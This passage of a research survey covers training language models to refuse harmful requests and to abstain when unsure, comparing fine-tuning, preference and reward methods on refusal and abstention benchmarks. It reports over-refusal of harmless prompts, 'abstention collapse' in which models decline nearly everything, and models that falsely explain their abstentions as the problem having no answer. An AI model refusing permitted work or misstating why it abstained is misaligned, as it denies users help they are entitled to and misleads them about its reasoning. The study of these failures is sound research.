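Examples of refusing harmful requests don't have to match what a particular model knows, and they don't need to be numerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues as finding that models respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts when refusals make up about 5% of the training data. In its own rerun, which added 1,000 refusals to 20,000 ordinary answers, the rate of safe responses was 95% for Qwen2.5-7B, 93% for Llama 3 8B and 72% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B.

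After this training, the models also refused many harmless prompts. Qwen2.5-7B refused 34% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 66% of those in OR-Bench. These prompts only sound dangerous, like "How do I kill a Python process?"

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains this by looking at how training on one prompt affects another. If the model trains on prompt *x* with response *y*, the probability of the same response to a different prompt *x*′ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity between the two:

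$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

The similarity *K* between two prompts is high when the model's responses to them depend on its weights in much the same way. It was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound like them, and SFT left it roughly unchanged. Training on each refusal of a harmful prompt therefore also made the model more likely to refuse similar-sounding harmless prompts. Even "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" had a refusal probability of about 10% during part of the training.

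An obvious remedy is to add near-miss prompts, which sound harmful but deserve an answer, together with good answers. The training data still contains only good examples. The table shows the share of OR-Bench prompts that each model answered. None of these prompts were in the training data.

| Model | Refusals only | With answered near misses | With the two kinds separated first |
|---|---|---|---|
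| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 59% | 85% |

The near misses helped one of the three models. They came from XSTest, and Qwen2.5-7B still refused 26% of XSTest prompts even after training on answers to them.

The last column shows the results of adding a stage before SFT that trained the model to push its internal activations for 500 harmful prompts away from those for 250 harmless look-alikes. Safety stayed about the same or improved, though a judge model rated the two larger models' responses somewhat lower. This stage used no bad completions, only prompts sorted into harmful and harmless, which good-only data already provide. So the data already contained the information needed for a better boundary, but ordinary SFT made poor use of it.

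### What the refusal says

Most refusals in training data open with a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and go on to a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the two. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary answers and 256 refusals, and changed only how the refusals were worded. A rationale alone still withholds the answer, as when a model asked how to blow up a house replies that this is illegal and could kill people. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with one figure for each of two test sets:

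| Refusals in the training data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Statement only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| Rationale only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Rationale that names the request | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |

Dropping the stock statement made the model answer far more harmless prompts, but also a few more harmful ones. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. Rationales that named the requested act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") did better than vaguer ones ("This kind of behaviour is illegal").

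The refusal statement seems to lower compliance because it is the same every time. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of each rationale, the model answered only 44% and 46% of the harmless prompts in the two sets, though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of a fixed one raised compliance to 55% on both sets, still below rationales alone. A fixed opening is probably easy for the model to associate with surface features that the harmful prompts share, such as the word "shoot". The first words of a rationale, however, depend on what the request is about.

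They tested this by adding the stock statement only where the training prompt contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts about shooting (photographs, for example) instead of 88%, and its behaviour on prompts with "drug", "kill" and "steal" barely changed. The result for "money" is less clear, because compliance on those prompts fell sharply whichever word they chose.

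This matters for how much a model can learn from a dataset of only good examples, because a refusal that gives a specific reason includes part of the condition for refusing in the completion itself. The refusals in the response-tuning experiment did this.

A developer whose model declines too much or too little may be able to correct this without retraining it. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain and colleagues put a special marker at the start of every training response, one kind for answers and another for declines. The fine-tuned model then produces a marker before anything else. The developer can have the model decline only when the probability of the decline marker passes a threshold, and can change that threshold at any time. Using a separate marker for each kind of decline allows a different threshold for each. This is useful because several of the methods above mainly shift the overall rate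 of declining, and the threshold can shift it back, though it doesn't improve how well the model ranks prompts.

### Do models only copy the surface of abstention?

Kim and Kim's results suggest that a model can learn refusal as a verbal habit. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* similarly argues that training teaches models to imitate abstention instead of expressing real doubt.

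The main experiment uses logic problems whose conclusions are either true or false. Adding a third option, "Unknown", made three commercial models choose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. The paper calls this abstention inflation. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, dropping from 62% to 23% on the harder of two problem sets. An extra "Unknown" option made little difference on ordinary multiple-choice exams.

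The wording of the abstention option hardly mattered. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" or "Triangular" changed the abstention rate by at most six points. One model's output described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty" when giving the reason for picking it.

When the researchers removed the option and asked again, the models got about 66% of these problems right. Guessing would get 50%, so a model that could solve about a third of the problems and guessed at the rest would also score about 66%. The result therefore doesn't prove, as the paper claims, that the models could have answered. By Chow's rule, a model with a 66% chance of being right should abstain if a wrong answer loses more than about two points.

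The models' written reasoning also makes their abstentions look a lot like real uncertainty. An automatic classifier judged that the reasoning led to the right conclusion in 41% of abstained cases and to the wrong one in 37%, though it misread about a third of all reasoning even without the extra option. The models also abstained more on problems with more steps, and chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer. It is fairly sensible to guess that "Cerulean" means neither when it is a third option next to "True" and "False".

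The charge is better supported by the models' explanations of their abstentions. When asked whether they had been unable to solve the problem or the problem had no answer, they chose the second explanation at least 95% of the time, although every problem had an answer. The paper suggests that this comes from the training data, which pairs the same completion with questions nobody can answer and questions that are too hard for the model, so nothing in the data teaches the difference. Training on abstentions that state their reason might fix this, as specific rationales did for refusals, but neither paper tested it.

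The tendency does seem to come from instruction tuning. Among three versions of Olmo 3 7B, adding the option raised the internal score for "Unknown" most in the version that had gone through SFT. The difference between tuned and pretrained Gemma models was large at small sizes but had mostly disappeared by 26 to 31 billion parameters, so the tendency may be less of a problem in the largest current models.

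### From one subject to another

An and colleagues tested whether models trained to abstain on trivia questions would also abstain on other material, and they did. After *R-Tuning*, Llama 3 abstained on 98% of questions about invented entities and 92% of questions with false premises, compared with 78% and 50% when a prompt told it to abstain if unsure. With Qwen3, *R-Tuning* did worse than the prompt on invented entities (78% against 86%). These tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that abstained on everything would have scored 100%.

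A high score for abstaining can also be misleading when a model knows few of the answers. With *R-Tuning*, Llama 3 got an F1 score of 96 for abstaining on SimpleQA, which is very hard for small models. A model that knew only one answer in twenty would score 97 by abstaining every time.

A test with supplied passages is more informative because it counts both right and wrong answers. Each passage contained the answer, so a wrong answer meant the model had misread the passage.

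| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| *R-Tuning* | 61% | 12% | 27% |
| Clear cases only | 56% | 9% | 35% |

Learning to abstain on forgotten trivia thus made the model abstain more often on passages it would have misread than on passages it would have read correctly. *R-Tuning* gave up 10 right answers to avoid 17 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.6 points. Training on only the clear cases gave up another 5 right answers to avoid another 3 wrong ones. This model had the better combined score, but the additional abstentions are worthwhile only if the penalty is about two points or more.

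Transfer is weaker between different reasons for abstaining. Luo and colleagues used questions with unknown answers and questions with false premises to choose which responses to rewrite, and recall rose substantially on new questions of those two kinds. On questions with missing details, their chosen examples often did worse than random ones. The same approach strengthened refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B, but its score for handling XSTest's harmless prompts fell from 0.52 to 0.25 when the highest-scoring examples were rewritten. Similarly, Jain and colleagues' model rarely declined questions about very recent events until they added examples of that kind. A developer who wants a model to abstain for several reasons should probably include good examples of each.

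## Whether the model needs feedback on its own answers

Schulman argued that imitation can teach a model to say "I don't know", but that teaching it when to say so requires reinforcement learning. The relabelled datasets in the last section count against the strong form of that claim, since they contain only good completions. But building them still required grading the model's own answers, and those grades go out of date as training changes what the model can answer. Reinforcement learning grades fresh answers throughout training, so it might better teach the model when to abstain.

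### Learning from comparisons and from scores

Preference optimisation methods such as DPO learn from pairs of responses, one marked as better. The DPO loss for a better response *y*<sup>+</sup> and a worse one *y*<sup>−</sup> is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where π is the model in training, π<sub>0</sub> is a copy from before training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the scale. Unlike the SFT loss, this one has a term for the bad response. If *y*<sup>+</sup> is "I don't know" and *y*<sup>−</sup> is an invented film title, training pushes their probabilities apart. The bad responses can come from any model, though, so preference data aren't always feedback on the model's own answers.

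In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt and a program or judge scores each one. Training then makes responses that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common version, also divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of the scores.

### What abstaining has to earn

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes *Reinforced Hesitation*, which turns Chow's rule into a training signal by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time. Answering earns 0.3 − 0.7λ on average, so abstaining earns more once λ is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

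Some researchers reward the model for abstaining instead of penalizing it for errors. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Under that scheme, the model should still answer a question it has a 30% chance of getting right, because answering earns 0.3 on average and abstaining earns only 0.1.

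| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Average for answering | Better choice at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.30 | Answer |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.125 | Answer |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.40 | Abstain |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | −1.80 | Abstain |

The fourth row is the reward in *TruthRL*. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this reward fixes the break-even point at 50% for every question. *TIAR* proposes raising the reward for abstaining as the model's success rate falls, from 0 when half of its attempts succeed to 1 when they all fail. For the 30% question, that would be about 0.4. The break-even point stays at 50%, but the model has a stronger incentive to abstain on hopeless questions than on borderline ones.

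### A response the model never tries

A reward for abstaining has no effect until the model abstains. If each response counts as a single choice, the average update to the score of a response *r* is proportional to

$$\pi(r)\,\big(R(r) - \bar{R}\big)$$

where π(*r*) is the probability of the response, *R*(*r*) is its reward and *R̄* is the model's average reward on that question. Take the 30% question with a penalty of 1. If the model already abstains 10% of the time, its average reward is −0.36 and the push towards abstaining is 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036. If it abstains 0.1% of the time, the push is 0.0004, and if it never abstains there is no push at all.

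A single SFT example whose answer is "I don't know" has a much larger effect. Its push is 1 − π(*r*). For the model that abstains 0.1% of the time, that is 0.999, about 2,500 times as large. So a few demonstrations can get the model to start abstaining, and rewards can then adjust when it does. A prompt instruction may serve the same purpose if it makes the model abstain sometimes.

The problem is most severe in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which adds a special token that stops the model partway through its reasoning and triggers a refusal or deferral. The original model gives this token zero probability, which makes the usual penalty for drifting from the original model undefined for that token. The paper therefore computes the penalty over the other tokens only. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining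 and, according to a later paper on abstention, found that limited exploration was a problem on open-ended tasks.

Once a model abstains at all, it can start to abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) calls this abstention collapse and traces it to groups of samples that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose the model writes eight responses to the question it gets right 30% of the time, and four of them are answers. All four will be wrong 24% of the time, and the abstentions then get the highest reward in the group. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the spread of the rewards, which cancels out the size of the penalty. In such a group, a penalty of 0.1 for a wrong answer pushes the model towards abstaining as hard as a penalty of 3.

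### Abstain-R1, stage by stage

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT on about 4,600 example responses written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. On unanswerable questions, these responses abstain and then say what is missing. Liang and colleagues then trained the model with rewards, using GRPO on a mixture of maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable.

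Their reward depends on the kind of problem, leaving aside a point for correct formatting:

- On an answerable problem, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1.
- On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earns 0.3, plus another 0.7 if a small judge model accepts the explanation of what is missing. Anything else earns 0.

This reward is almost the reverse of the three-valued reward. On an answerable problem that the model gets right 30% of the time, answering earns 0.3 on average and admitting ignorance earns −1. The reward can teach a model to notice missing information, but it discourages abstaining on problems that are merely too hard for the model.

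The results below come from a test set of about 2,900 questions. The last column counts only abstentions that correctly explained why the question had no answer.

| Training | Right answers on answerable questions | False refusal rate | Abstention recall | Abstains and explains correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 19% | 9% | 1% |
| SFT only | 55% | 17% | 52% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53% | 13% | 65% | 9% |
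| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57% | 20% | 68% | 55% |
| SFT on more examples | 47% | 24% | 78% | 64% |

The third row fits the exploration argument well. The untrained model already answered "I don't know" fairly often, though mostly to the wrong questions. This gave training some correct abstentions to reward, and the model learned from rewards alone to abstain on more suitable questions. But it almost never gave a correct explanation before training, and it barely learned to without demonstrations.

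The last row is the most relevant to Schulman's claim. Liang and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with extra SFT data, which consisted of good responses that DeepSeek-V3 wrote to the same maths problems. The gap between recall and false refusals was then 54 points, compared with 48 after both stages. The model learned this condition at least as well without any scores for its own outputs. It gave fewer right answers, which is one reason Liang and colleagues prefer their two-stage method. The result covers only questions with a flaw that a reader could find, and the test questions came from much the same sources as the training data.

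Putting five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised the untrained model's recall from 9% to 59% and its false refusal rate from 19% to 23%. Much of what both kinds of training achieved was therefore probably to draw out an ability the model already had.

### Rewards that leave abstention out

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only right answers, as in the first row of the table of rewards. Abstaining then never gets a higher reward than guessing, so training should gradually remove it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this is why abstention recall fell slightly in the last stage of Tulu 3's training, which used reinforcement learning on maths and on instructions that a program can check.

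*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found larger losses in four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable maths problems before reinforcement learning and 8% afterwards. Refusals also fell outside maths, on the factual questions in SelfAware. This is strong evidence that feedback on a model's own answers isn't sufficient, since the model got plenty of feedback but none that favoured declining.

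The paper's remedy is to mix a dataset called Synthetic Unanswerable Math into the training problems. Liang and colleagues also used this dataset. When they removed the unanswerable problems from training, their model's recall was only 4%, but it answered 68% of answerable questions correctly, more than any other version.

Wang and colleagues made a quarter of their maths problems unanswerable and added trivia questions, with the reward of 0.1 for abstaining. Qwen3-4B went from declining 5.5% of unanswerable maths problems to declining 78%. Its results on TriviaQA, where every question has an answer, are more informative about ignorance:

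| Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| After | 41% | 19% | 40% |

The model gave more right answers after it started abstaining on 40% of the questions. Abstaining at random would probably have lost many right answers, so the model must have withheld mostly answers that would have been wrong. The training questions came from TriviaQA as well, which may have helped.

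The other model they trained, MiMo-7B, learned to abstain before it learned to answer better. Its rate of wrong answers dropped within about 40 training steps, while its accuracy hardly changed until later. That order makes sense if the model can abstain by giving the same response to every question, since correct answers differ from question to question.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model would keep abstaining without being told to. In half of the training prompts, they included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested the model without the instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

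The exploration problem may explain this. If the model abstained during training only when the prompt included an instruction allowing it to, it never earned a reward for abstaining on the half of the prompts without that instruction. It would then have learned to abstain only when the question has no answer and the instruction is present. Demonstrations of abstaining without the instruction might have prevented this, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that. They recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt.

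### Good examples compared with marked pairs

If a model needed to see bad responses to learn to abstain, preference methods should beat SFT. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with three preference methods on models that answer questions about images. The preference methods were DPO, SimPO (a variant of DPO that needs no copy of the original model) and ORPO (which adds a preference term to the SFT loss). The training set had 10,000 examples, and the test had 900 questions that the image couldn't settle. The table shows how often each model declined to answer them.

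| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 27% | 35% |
| SFT | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| ORPO | 84% | 87% | 94% |
| DPO | 40% | 31% | 89% |
| SimPO | 20% | 28% | 39% |

SFT raised refusals the most in all three models, and the only preference method that consistently came close includes the SFT loss. So the models didn't need examples of bad responses to start refusing. But as many as 31% of the smallest model's responses after SFT, and 33% after ORPO, mixed refusal language with an attempted answer.

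The comparison doesn't establish that SFT taught a better condition for refusing. To check for false refusals, Suresh and colleagues asked each model to describe 176 images, and none refused. That request is easy to tell apart from the test questions. A harder check would use questions in the same style as the unanswerable ones, but about details the image does show.

Both Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 abstained more after preference training than after SFT, which suggests that preference methods work better in ordinary post-training. Imitation alone was probably enough for Suresh and colleagues because they built their training set around unanswerable questions. In a general SFT mixture with few abstentions, most examples teach the model to answer.

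### A better condition or a different threshold

If feedback improves the condition for declining, and doesn't just make the model readier to abstain, recall should rise without many more false refusals.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that, depending on the penalty, training led a model either to answer nearly all questions or to abstain on nearly all of them. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with numerical answers, using the three-valued reward and a prompt that allowed "I don't know". Before training, the model abstained on 2% of problems. When trained with a penalty below a critical value, it kept answering nearly everything, including most of the problems on which abstaining would have earned a higher reward. At four times the critical value, it abstained on at least 99% of 500 new problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts.

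Between those extremes, with a penalty 25% above the critical one, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest. So rewards taught it to take difficulty into account, but far less precisely than Chow's rule requires. Larger models may do better, since this one is very small by current standards.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests whether models tuned to abstain still do so when they should in a new setting, questions about the video game *Minecraft*. Each model gets five passages from an old copy of the game's wiki, but 300 of the 1,000 questions concern features added later, such as how much protection copper horse armour gives. A model passes these only if it answers that it lacks the information. Answering that copper horse armour doesn't exist counts as a failure, because the model has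 no way to establish that.

They tested Abstain-R1 and two sizes of Trust-Align, a model trained by preference optimisation to abstain when the supplied documents don't contain the answer. The false refusal rates below are calculated from the reported attempt rates, except in the two rows marked "about", which use the reported accuracies.

| Model | Abstention recall | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
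| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36% | about 2% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Abstain-R1's prompt | 76% | 24% |
| Abstain-R1 | 88% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57% | about 4% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 90% | 57% |

Thakur and colleagues compared these models with 40 other configurations, plotting how often each abstained correctly against how often it attempted answerable questions. The tuned models matched or came close to the best trade-offs the other configurations had achieved. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, matched Abstain-R1's recall with fewer false refusals. They conclude that tuning moved models along this trade-off without improving on it.

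That is right about the end result, but comparing each tuned model with its own starting point is a better way to judge what the training taught. Most of the other models are much larger, and the untuned 3B model started well short of the edge. Gemma 3 27B attempted about as many answerable questions as the untuned model and had a recall of 71%.

Trust-Align does poorly on that comparison. If training had multiplied the odds of declining every question by the same factor, the 3B model's recall would have exceeded 95% when its false refusals reached 56%. Its actual recall was 89%, so it became somewhat worse at distinguishing which questions to decline in this setting. This is partly because Trust-Align learned to ignore anything not in the documents, whereas this benchmark lets models use their own knowledge.

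Abstain-R1 did better, though much of its rise in recall came from its prompt, which took the untuned model from 36% to 76%. With the same prompt, training added 12 points of recall and 3 points of false refusals. If training had only raised the odds of abstaining equally on every question, the same rise in false refusals would have come with about 3 points of recall. The two-stage training therefore seems to have slightly improved the model's ability to tell when to abstain, even on questions with supplied passages, which it had never trained on.

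Choosing training questions that make the reward for abstaining harder to earn can also help a model learn to abstain only when it should. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained a system in which one role searches for documents and another answers from them. The answering role earns a reward for a right answer if the documents are sufficient, and for abstaining if they aren't. Park and colleagues expected this role to abstain too much, because abstaining is an easy way to earn the reward when the documents are insufficient, while earning it with sufficient documents requires a right answer.

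The remedy was to add irrelevant documents to sets that already contained the answer, so that irrelevant documents were no longer a reliable sign that the model should abstain. The trained model abstained on questions it would have answered much less accurately than the rest, so the system could use an abstention to trigger another search or a request to the user, which is a form of deferral.

The clearest improvement in the condition came from feedback that didn't change how the model answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) sampled four answers from Qwen3-14B to each of 2,000 trivia questions and marked each answer right or wrong. They then trained a small add-on to predict those marks from the question and answer. The system shows an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeds a chosen threshold.

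They compared this selector with the original model's own confidence, after calibrating both on 500 other questions. At thresholds of 65% and 85%, the averages for every 100 new TriviaQA questions work out as follows:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's calibrated confidence | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Trained selector | 26 | 4 | 69 |

The selector showed ten more right answers with no increase in errors. Lowering the threshold on the old confidence scores to show more answers would almost certainly have let through more wrong ones. But the selector needed wrong answers to learn from, which fits the theorem that labelled errors make hallucination detection possible.

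Reinforcement learning was less successful in the same study. Terven and colleagues tried comparing more responses at once, training on each question under several thresholds, and matching the penalty to the threshold stated in the prompt. None of these changes consistently helped. The runs were small, with 504 training questions each and no prior training on demonstrations, so they don't rule out gains from longer training.

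The selector also generalized poorly to other questions. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, it still beat the original confidence scores, but it accepted so many wrong answers that abstaining on every question would have scored higher.
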